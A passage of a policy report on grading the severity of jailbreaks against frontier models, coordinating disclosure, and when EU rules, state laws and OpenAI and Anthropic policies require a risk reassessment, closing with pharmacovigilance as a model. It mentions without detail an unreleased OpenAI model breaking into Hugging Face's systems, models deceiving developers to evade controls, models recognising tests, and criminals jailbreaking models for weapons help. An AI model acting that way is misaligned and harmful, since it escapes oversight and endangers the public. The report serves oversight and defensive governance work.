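The rule against lowering a score presumably limits the developer's discretion but still allows later rescoring, since the Log4Shell example would otherwise make no sense. Because scores can change, each one needs a date. The developer should rescore a jailbreak when someone publishes it and when a new tool or model offers the same help. For instance, the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro may already have lowered the scores of many Fable 5 jailbreaks.

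A low score makes a jailbreak report less urgent, but the developer should still keep the details. A universal jailbreak of a weak model scores CJS-0 if the model can't do anything new, and under the stop rule nobody records that it was universal. The next model may be far more capable and have the same weakness. For example, a jailbreak posted for one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor. Developers should therefore fill in all four axes even when the stop rule applies, and test every universal jailbreak on the next model before they release that model.

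### How CNAS would rank a jailbreak

CNAS proposed its own four axes a few days before Anthropic's draft appeared.

| What an assessor wants to know | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help? | Capability gain | Unlocks: from minor or already available help to severe harms otherwise out of reach |
| How many requests does it work on? | Breadth | Universality: one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields |
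| Does it keep working through a long task? | No separate axis | Depth: a single answer, a conversation, or a long task by an agent |
| How much work is it to use? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
| Who can get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion: from one expert team to a prompt that anyone can copy |

Depth is the most useful addition. A jailbreak that gets one answer about hacking may fail when the attacker asks the model to carry out an attack over several hours, because the classifiers have many more chances to catch it. The UK's AI Security Institute needed days longer for attacks with several steps than for single questions when it tested Fable 5. Anthropic's scale might reflect this difference under capability gain or breadth, depending on the scorer.

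CNAS provides no points or formula for ranking jailbreaks, so two assessors could agree on every axis and still rank two jailbreaks differently. It is more specific about responses, which range from patching the jailbreak, to making broader repairs, to limiting access to users with verified identities, to withdrawing the model from the public. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. Neither CNAS nor Anthropic specifies which rating calls for which response, except that Anthropic promises immediate measures for the worst class.

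A rival scoring system shows how much the choice of axes matters. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of AI companies affected, BM the share of models affected, RT the share of test subjects on which the jailbreak works, and FD the average fidelity of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces answers with an average fidelity of 80%. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95.

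0DIN's formula doesn't measure whether the answers give an attacker anything new, so a jailbreak that scores 6.95 could be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. Anthropic's scale, however, doesn't measure how many companies a jailbreak affects. 0DIN's score is useful for deciding whom to warn, but a developer estimating harm needs something closer to Anthropic's.

### Disputed scores

Developers currently grade the jailbreaks of their own models. They like to advertise how well their safeguards survive testing, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue gives them an incentive to play down successful attacks. In FAR.AI's experience, companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to fix the problems.

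Anthropic's rule against lowering a score is meant to limit this sort of bias, but it applies only after the developer has chosen the points. In the example of the public, effortless jailbreak, lowering capability gain from 1 to 0 changes the result from 13 points to CJS-0. A developer that wanted to avoid a high rating would only need to score capability gain too low, and that judgement would be hard to prove wrong.

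Capability gain is also what honest people are most likely to disagree about, because they have to choose a baseline. Anthropic's draft compares the jailbreak with the tools and information that attackers already have. If one jailbreak works on four companies' models, each company could score the capability gain as zero by saying that attackers can get the same help from the other three. To avoid this, a shared standard should compare a jailbroken model with other models whose safeguards are working, or with open-weight models that have none. It should treat a jailbreak that works on several models as one finding.

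The scale probably wouldn't have settled June's dispute over Fable 5 either. Anthropic's reruns on weaker models would imply a rating of CJS-0, while officials feared the technique could be used for much more. They could have agreed on the rubric and still disagreed about which tasks to score.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert who applies a published rubric. To overrule the expert, a developer would need approval from its leadership and would have to count the case in published statistics. This would be cheaper than having outsiders grade every report, and the statistics would show whether a company often overruled experts. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could also check some scores, if their assignments covered it.

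Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns against relying on a single score, drawing on two decades of experience with CVSS. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, used to base repair deadlines on CVSS scores but now uses a broader decision procedure. CVSS scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. The danger of a jailbreak also depends on the system, and the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. Anthropic's four axes don't cover what the model can reach, so a business that builds on the model would have to add this itself, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't.

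The newsletter also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies it rates, and suggests handing it to a body such as OWASP, a security organisation with a scoring project for AI flaws. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of that project. So far, the industry has kept control of scoring. On 10 November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a CVSS-style system. It grades a jailbreak by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. This is the most important change since Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August, because a scale from the Forum could bind more companies than one from Anthropic. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hope to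 launch by early 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). That body could own the scale, but this wouldn't resolve the newsletter's concern about trust.

### Why biology needs a different scale

There is no agreed scale for ranking jailbreaks that reveal information about biological weapons. Anthropic's bounty grades answers for detail and accuracy, but these don't measure how much an answer adds to someone's capabilities. A short hint about why an experiment keeps failing might help someone far more than a detailed, accurate answer, which may repeat a textbook.

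In cybersecurity, a developer can measure capability gain by giving the same task to weaker models and running the exploits they produce. In biology, it can't make a pathogen to test whether the instructions work, so experts have to judge the answers by comparing them with a large scientific literature and with the practical knowledge that a novice lacks.

Ease of weaponisation would also need a new definition for biology. In Anthropic's draft, it measures how much skill with AI models an attacker needs, because a program can carry out much of a cyberattack once it has been written. In biology, most of the work that remains after a model gives instructions happens in a laboratory. A scale that left out this work would overrate jailbreaks that are easy to copy but produce instructions few people could follow.

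Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to agree on severity scales for other catastrophic risks and to build on existing standards such as BioTIER where they can. Until developers agree, each could at least publish the criteria its bounty already uses, in enough detail for a biosecurity expert to apply them. It wouldn't have to publish the questions or answers.

### Warning other companies

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a warning about one member's model reaches the others in hours, in months or not at all.

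The bounty terms make the agreement more important. A participant who has signed Anthropic's NDA may be unable to warn OpenAI, but the terms allow Anthropic to share what it receives. Developers could adopt a rule that whenever they confirm a universal jailbreak, they check whether it works on rival models and warn the companies affected. Companies outside the Forum would still depend on someone choosing to contact them.

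Researchers can now also report AI flaws through the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled software flaws since 1988. It accepts reports, coordinates repairs among all the affected companies, and publishes an advisory after a period of secrecy called an embargo. No single company owns the finding or can suppress it forever. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Researchers without contacts at the companies can use it to report flaws, but developers still have to choose to take part.

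Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would verify each submitter's identity, grade each jailbreak with help from outside specialists, and notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time. After an embargo, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a fund the companies provide, and release statistics on how often each model fails and how long repairs take. Researchers would then deal with one set of terms instead of five or six.

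CNAS would give much of this work to the US government, with CAISI and the NSA running the process and meeting developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Those agencies have security expertise and classified information that a new nonprofit would lack. But after June, a company might hesitate to volunteer a finding to a government that could take its model offline. Consistent grading by a private clearinghouse might reduce this worry but wouldn't remove it, since the clearinghouse would also notify governments.

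Besides notifying the US government of significant jailbreaks, Anthropic will give officials its threat intelligence reports before publishing them. It will also take part in a government clearinghouse for cybersecurity flaws set up under an executive order of 2 June.

Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose each organisation that receives a jailbreak independently has a 2% chance of leaking it before everyone has fixed the vulnerability. The chance of a leak is then about 6% with three recipients and about 18% with ten. A clearinghouse would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks for the most capable models, which criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, a terrorist group, trains members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks, so malicious users could quickly adopt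 a leaked technique.

Most recipients don't need the full jailbreak report. A company can use the prompt and a few harmless test questions to check whether its model is vulnerable, so it doesn't need to see the answers about weapons. Government officials may need only the severity score, the models affected and the expected repair date. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix the copies already in use, but it needs enough detail to protect its hosted version and its next release.

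Developers could set one date for announcing that a jailbreak exists and how serious it is, and a later date, if any, for releasing the technique. With a single fixed deadline for everything, they would sometimes publish an attack that still works. Withholding everything until the slowest company is ready would leave the public uninformed for a long time, especially if Google is right that some repairs take sustained work. Anthropic's 30 and 45 days for other people's software would be a reasonable starting point for the announcement, with the same exception Anthropic allows itself when there is a compelling security reason to wait.

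## When laws and company policies require a new assessment

The laws that apply to a developer and the promises it has made determine whether it may fix a confirmed jailbreak and leave its safety case unchanged. The EU has the most detailed rules on when to reopen a risk assessment. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws, and OpenAI and Anthropic have written their own policies. The important questions about each are whether the developer must monitor outside research, which events require it to reassess a model, how long it has, and who checks.

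### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with large-scale attacks. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025 as part of a wider Code of Practice, describes one way to comply. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that these obligations would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

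Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the Code gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report. The report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. In effect, the Code requires a safety case and a list of the defeaters the developer can foresee. DeepMind's scheming case had no such list, as its reviewers complained. In such a list, the developer of the hypothetical model M might write that its inability argument fails if anyone gets M to solve 20 of the 40 practice break-ins.

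After release, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the company listed in advance has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for instance because it has new tools or more computation at run time.
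- People are using the model in materially different ways or have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Developments have materially weakened the "external validity" of the company's evaluations, materially improved the best evaluation methods, or given some other reason to think the risk assessment materially inaccurate.

So the Code covers outside advances that undermine earlier evaluations. External validity means that a result holds outside the test, so a study showing that practice break-ins don't predict success on real networks would be grounds for updating M's report. A much better way to elicit hacking skills could also be grounds for an update, even before anybody had tried it on M.

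Jailbreaks are a less certain case, because none of the five examples mentions safeguards. A jailbreak would have to count as "some other reason", unless the company had listed it in advance. Elsewhere, the Code lists safeguards becoming "materially less effective" as a reason to review the company's overall safety framework, rather than the report on one model. Still, companies following the Code are meant to interpret each term in light of its purpose, so a company would have a weak argument for ignoring a serious jailbreak.

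The Code also requires companies to look for relevant information. Before release, they must gather it by methods such as web searches, literature reviews and market analyses of other models. After release, they must monitor the model, and the Code suggests eleven ways to do this, including bug bounties, public leaderboards, support for independent research, and watching software repositories and online forums. To find out about serious incidents, companies must also review sources such as research papers. But the Code lists these methods and sources only as examples, so a company that ran a bug bounty and collected users' complaints, but gave little attention to academic work on attacks, might still be able to argue that its monitoring was "appropriate".

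Companies normally have to give a number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and usually can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are much more generous than Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounty terms, which require researchers to get the company's consent to publish. But the protection is for evaluators the company has selected, and may not cover bounty participants.

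### Deadlines and enforcement in the EU

Under the Code, a company should finish updating a Model Report "within a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of grounds for the update. The Code sets specific deadlines for reporting actual harm. A company has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. The Code sets no fixed number of days for a published technique that makes one of these events more likely.

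The phrase "becomes aware" is also a problem because the duty to update starts only when a company learns of a paper. A company that misses a paper for three months has no update to make during that time, though it would have had to start work at once if it had read the paper the day it appeared. The duty to monitor is supposed to prevent this, but it's hard to prove that a company should have found a particular paper sooner.

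The Code has a scheduled update as well. A company must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

The exception for unchanged models is awkward because, after someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a company could argue that its model is the same as before and skip the scheduled update. It would then have to update the report only if it judged that the jailbreak had materially undermined its justification. The drafters probably wanted to spare companies from resubmitting identical reports. That is sensible, but the exception should also require that nothing important has changed outside the company.

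An update requires the company to repeat the full process of identifying and analysing risks, though it can reuse any parts that still hold. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it has to strengthen its safeguards and, where necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The AI Office then gets the updated report within five business days, redacted only where national security laws require it. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days if it sends an interim version first. The AI Office therefore gets far more information than the public, but it may lack the means to use it. When the Code came out, the experts who had led the drafting wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also complained that it was "nobody's job" at the office to scan the frontier of AI development, and proposed a team for this. Without such a team, the AI Office could easily overlook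 the same papers as the companies it supervises.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it manages systemic risk, because the AI Act still applies to it. The Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission enforce its rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026 and fine companies that breach them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

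### OpenAI's version of the same rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is both the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code and the framework that California requires. OpenAI lists external research, literature reviews and market analyses among the sources for its risk assessments. It also treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. So OpenAI accepts in principle that somebody else's scaffold can show that its estimate is too low. But it doesn't promise to search for outside research at any particular interval, and elsewhere it writes only that it "may" rely on public research.

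Its rule for updates follows the Code closely. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting a model's risks, it will reassess the risks and update the Model Report "as appropriate". The examples are where the two texts differ. OpenAI gives three:

- further training that materially changes the model's capabilities
- new uses or integrations into OpenAI's systems that materially increase risk
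- a serious incident

The first two are OpenAI's own decisions, and the third usually means harm has already occurred. OpenAI leaves out near misses, incidents involving similar models, and the Code's example of developments that undermine earlier evaluations. It also leaves out the conditions it listed in advance, although it promises to document them.

These omissions don't reduce OpenAI's obligations, since both lists are only examples and the general rule is the same. The full version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may well contain the missing examples. But employees deciding whether a new paper matters will probably look for a similar example, and this document doesn't include one.

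OpenAI also states the six-month rule more loosely. The Code requires an updated report unless an exception applies, whereas OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" it. The Code lets a company skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed, while OpenAI would skip it if the capabilities "have not materially changed". OpenAI's wording omits means of acting, the category a new scaffold probably fits best.

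Both the update rule and the six-month check apply only to models subject to the EU AI Act. For its models generally, OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it has reason to believe a model's risks have materially changed. It also assesses the framework at least once a year, considering new capabilities, new safeguards and incidents at other companies.

OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the framework. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, and the company publishes material changes within 30 days. The AI Office is the only outside body with a duty to check whether OpenAI reassessed a model when it should have.

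### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's second policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, covers its own approach to the most serious risks and can go beyond what the law requires. Under the framework, last updated in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise this policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds described in the framework, and that most of the document dated from 2023. The revision had become more urgent after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities.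 Both discoveries concerned OpenAI's own models, so they provide little evidence of how the company would respond to a published paper.

OpenAI has set itself a very short deadline for responding to possible security breaches. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it describes how it now monitors models during training and testing. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue. Checking a published attack takes days, but OpenAI could apply the same principle by restricting a model if the company can't show within, say, a week that the attack fails.

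The announcement gave no date for the new framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing thresholds when it named Astra the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement framework by early December.

### What Anthropic dropped and what it added

Anthropic's earlier policies used elapsed time to account for improvements in elicitation. From October 2024, Anthropic had to carry out a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines training computation with gains in efficiency, or six months of accumulated improvements from further training and elicitation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept this rule. Because six months of progress was enough to require a new assessment, nobody had to judge whether a particular paper was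 important.

Anthropic dropped the rule in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model in public use on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication.

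Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Both rules concern new models, so they don't require an analysis after an outside discovery about an existing model, such as Amazon's finding about Fable 5.

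Anthropic could therefore take months to address a finding publicly. Suppose it publishes a report on 1 March that covers the situation as of 30 January. The report can leave out a paper that appears on 31 January, and the next report may not come until 1 September, seven months after the paper. Anthropic can include later information, and it would presumably act on a dangerous finding without waiting for a report. But the policy doesn't require it to explain publicly before September whether its argument still holds.

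The new schedule is stricter than the old one in one respect, because every public model appears in every report. But the policy doesn't specify that the evaluation results have to be new, so Anthropic could cover an older model by repeating the scores from its release, even if elicitation has improved a lot since then. The old rule existed to prevent that, and Anthropic could restore it by requiring fresh elicitation for any model whose scores are more than six months old.

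As part of its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to use red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence for "continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks". As AI takes over more of its research, Anthropic also plans to make its internal red team better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. This goal is ambitious, but the comparison covers only people who accepted the bounty's terms. Neither commitment specifies how serious a jailbreak must be before Anthropic reopens its risk analysis.

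One duty in the policy does depend on developments elsewhere. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could match it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so. The policy has no equivalent duty to respond when an outsider develops a better attack, but one could be added in a single sentence.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers models that pass the threshold for automated AI research and its redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. Anthropic said in November that it had met that threshold, so its next heavily redacted report should probably get such a review. Reviewers have about 30 days to comment publicly. About once a year, a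 third party also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. It doesn't assess substance, so it could confirm that a report came out on time without checking whether the report had missed an important paper.

This isn't a complete account of Anthropic's obligations, because the company deals with legal requirements in separate documents. It has also signed the EU Code, whose broader duty to update applies to its models in Europe. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy.

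### Baselines that don't move

For some of their thresholds, both companies fix the baseline at a past date so that a free rival tool can't reduce a model's measured uplift.

OpenAI defines its middle tier for chemical and biological risk by how much a model helps a novice who otherwise has only the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. So neither company can use a strong new open-weight model, from Moonshot for example, to argue that its own model has dropped back below these thresholds.

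Fixed baselines also reduce the work of monitoring, since a developer doesn't have to recalculate its thresholds whenever a rival releases something. But they don't measure how much difference the developer's model makes today, so the developer may end up paying for safeguards that block help anyone can already download. Anthropic's compromise seems reasonable. It allows itself to argue that its models add little to the risk that others already create, but if that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust both have to approve the report, and Anthropic has to describe how its models compare with competitors'.

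### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe what would trigger an update, but the developer chooses those triggers. A developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The law itself doesn't require a framework update or a new report when someone else discovers something about an existing model.

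A published attack, such as a universal jailbreak in a research paper, also doesn't count as a critical safety incident if nobody uses it to cause harm. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury that results from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, when this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

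New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to a November report in The Paypers. The 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but it also starts from an incident, so a developer doesn't violate it by being slow to read outside research.

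Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, may matter more for monitoring. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could ask to see which outside findings a developer considered, when, and why it dismissed them. Such an audit will work best if the developer has made specific promises, because it's hard to audit a company against a policy under which it "may" consult public research.

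### The rules compared

| | Must the developer follow outside research? | What requires a reassessment? | Deadline | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes, but it chooses the methods | Anything that materially undermines the justification, including outside developments | "Reasonable" time, plus a six-month update with exceptions | The AI Office, which sees the full report |
| OpenAI's framework | It lists research as a source, with no set search or interval | The same general rule, but no example about outside developments | None stated, plus a check every six months | Internal groups and boards, and the AI Office for EU purposes |
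| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | It looks for jailbreaks, with no stated duty to follow other research | The schedule, or a significantly more capable or riskier new model | Three to six months, or 30 days for some internal models | Leadership, the board and the Trust, with outside review in some cases |
| State laws | California has no express duty | In California, a yearly framework review and new or substantially modified models | For incidents, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | State authorities, and independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 |

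Suppose someone publishes a scaffold that lets M complete 24 practice break-ins instead of 9, exceeding its limit of 20. Under the EU Code, M's developer should have listed this as a condition that would end its justification, so it would have to reassess M in a reasonable time. Under OpenAI's framework, the general rule would also require a reassessment, though an employee could take longer to recognize that. Under Anthropic's policy, the developer could wait for its next Risk Report. California would require nothing unless the developer's own framework did.

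Suppose instead that the scaffold raises M only to 17. M is still below its limit of 20, but the increase exceeds the margin the developer allowed for a whole year. None of these texts clearly requires a reassessment here. "Materially undermined" could cover it, but a developer in a hurry would point out that M remains below the limit. A condition in the Model Report that mentions 17 as well as 20 would remove the doubt.

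### Fixed dates against event triggers

A fixed date is easy to enforce because anyone can see that a report is late, whereas outsiders rarely learn that a company read a paper and decided it wasn't important. A scheduled review can also catch a series of small findings, none of which would trigger a new assessment by itself.

Scheduled reports also reveal problems inside the company. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded its February verdict as a result. No outside paper could have prompted that correction. Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to discuss noteworthy cases in which the company's practices departed from the previous report, so the schedule at least required the company to write about the lapse.

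But reassessing only on fixed dates can leave new findings unexamined for months. If findings arrive at random, the average wait is half the interval, or three months under a six-month schedule. In the example with ten novices a year, uplift crossed the threshold about two and a half weeks after someone published a jailbreak. To be sure of acting within that time, a developer relying on dates alone would have to reassess its model about 21 times a year.

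Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, which the company later decided was too often. In an account of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. Some of its evaluations still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic concluded that the short interval had led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing, so it doubled the interval to six months.

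Google DeepMind began with a similar schedule. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

Anthropic's experience is the best support for the industry's objection that frequent updates create redundant paperwork. A rushed test that misses a capability and falsely reassures people is worse than a slow one, and staff who write the same report four times a year have less time to read outside research. But being three days late is a very small failure, and the missing elicitation techniques could equally be a sign that Anthropic had too few people working on evaluations. With its present revenue, Anthropic could afford to hire more.

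The objection is strong against frequent full assessments but much weaker against updates that follow a specific finding. The EU Code lets companies reuse whatever still holds and cover several models in one report if they need to be understood together. Each update also comes with a list of changes and the reasons for them. If a new scaffold raises M's score, the developer has to rerun the capability tests and reconsider the inability argument, but it doesn't have to rewrite its account of how it screens fine-tuning data. If the scaffold has no effect on M, two or three sentences in a log would be enough.

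A more serious problem with event triggers than paperwork is that the developer decides whether the event has happened. The EU Code and OpenAI's framework both use "materially" throughout without giving a numerical threshold. A company preparing a launch has a strong incentive to conclude that a new jailbreak isn't material. Numerical conditions would help, such as a score on a named test or the hours a red team needs to get past the safeguards. Companies could include them in the Code's list of conditions under which the justification would fail. If a company fills that list with vague statements, the AI Office should send the report back.

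Nobody could easily have written a numerical trigger for the discovery that models recognise tests, and a developer that checks only its listed conditions would miss similar surprises. Developers therefore also need a general rule like the Code's and a date by which they review everything they have set aside. The Code combines a general rule with a deadline well for a company's overall framework, which the company must assess when it has reason to or after 12 months, whichever comes sooner. The same approach, with a shorter interval and no exception for unchanged models, would work for Model Reports.

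A developer usually can't tell whether a technique is material until it has tried it on its own model, and none of these texts sets a time limit for that test, which comes before the deadline starts. Two deadlines would close this gap: a few days from publication to test a finding that appears to meet one of the developer's conditions, and a few weeks from a positive result to finish the update. Counting from publication would be hard on a company that honestly missed an obscure paper, so a regulator could excuse a late start if the company's records showed a serious search.

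## How drug makers monitor published research

A company that sells a medicine in the EU must search the medical literature on a schedule, report what it finds by a deadline, and keep records that an inspector can check. AI policies mostly lack this kind of duty. These requirements are part of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm after approval, which exists because trials are too small to reveal every risk. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of producing even one case.

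### The weekly search

The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI* (2014) tells companies to search widely used databases such as Medline and Embase at least once a week. They must also follow local journals in every country where they are approved to sell the drug. EMA replaced this edition in 2017 but kept the duty to search both. *Reports from the literature*, by the Dutch Medicines Evaluation Board, lists four local publications, lets companies choose the rest, and advises them to record the reasons for their search strategy.

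A company looks first for reports of individual patients. A report is valid if it has an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. If any of these is missing, the company must keep the report and try to complete it. The company also can't downgrade a case that the reporter considers serious, even if it disagrees, whereas AI developers grade the severity of jailbreaks of their own models.

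Companies have 15 days to report a serious case, such as a death or a hospital admission, and 90 days to report a non-serious one. If a paper's abstract contains the necessary information, EMA counts these days from the date of the search, even if nobody has read the abstract yet. With weekly searches, a serious case should reach the authorities within 22 days of appearing in the database. Under the EU's AI Code, by contrast, the reporting period begins only when a company becomes aware of a problem.

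Companies selling the same drug used to report the same papers repeatedly. Since 2015, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has run a shared literature monitoring service for substances that many companies sell. According to EMA's *Medical literature monitoring*, the service covers more than 300 groups of substances and 100 groups of herbal ones. Companies don't have to report cases from the literature that EMA searches for these substances, but they remain responsible for everything else.

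EMA's *Detailed guide regarding the monitoring of medical literature* (2015) describes how a contractor searches the largest literature database every weekday and two specialised ones every month, then screens each result within a day. The contractor records why it excluded a paper, and EMA publishes the results, so a company can check whether a paper about its drug was dismissed. The monitoring service created over 58,000 individual cases in its first ten years, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected drug reactions, holds nearly 18 million cases.

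The literature contributes a lot of evidence, but often late. *Impact of literature reports on drug safety signals* (Ochyra, Szewczyk and Przybylkowski, 2020) examined 73 pairs of a drug and a side effect that had led EMA to change the product information. About a third of the 4,160 case reports came from the literature, but the literature supplied the first report for only 12 of the 73 pairs. EMA's safety committee first discussed the pairs between 53 days and 13 years after the first published case. The study included only risks that regulators eventually acted on, so it can't show how many they missed.

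### From a report to a decision

One patient's reaction may be a coincidence, so regulators look for signals. A signal is information suggesting a new link between a drug and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, that is likely enough to justify checking. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) sets out the steps for handling a signal that regulators pursue. The committee in the table is the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC).

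| Step | What happens | Who does it | Standard time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices a possible link | Companies, national authorities or EMA | None, because the search is continuous |
| Validation | The evidence proves strong enough, and new enough, to analyse further | Whoever detected the signal | None |
| Confirmation | One regulator decides whether PRAC should consider it | The PRAC member or country responsible for the drug | 30 days |
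| Ranking | PRAC decides whether to investigate and how urgently | PRAC | None |
| Assessment | The company supplies data and PRAC weighs all the evidence | The company, then PRAC | Two months each |
| Recommendation | PRAC proposes a new warning, a study, another action or nothing | PRAC, with another committee's endorsement for some actions | Publication within a month |

To rank signals, regulators consider how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people take the drug, and whether the signal probably applies to similar drugs. They also consider what would happen to patients who stopped taking the drug and what else they could take.

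Confirmation and assessment alone can take five months. Urgent problems follow a faster route, which requires the company to notify the authorities within three working days of establishing that a problem qualifies. EMA asks companies not to overload this route with less urgent information. Regulators can also restrict a drug before finishing the assessment.

Most potential signals never reach PRAC. In 2025, EMA reviewed 1,201 of them in detail. PRAC took up 60 confirmed signals that year, 33 validated by EMA and 27 by national authorities. EMA therefore reviewed about 36 potential signals for each one it validated that PRAC took up.

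A company that closes a signal has to explain why. Under EMA's *Explanatory Note to GVP Module VII* (2026), the explanation should cover the source of the signal, the method of evaluation and the evidence for and against a causal link. The company can't reject a case solely because the original reporter thought the drug wasn't responsible.

### Rosiglitazone

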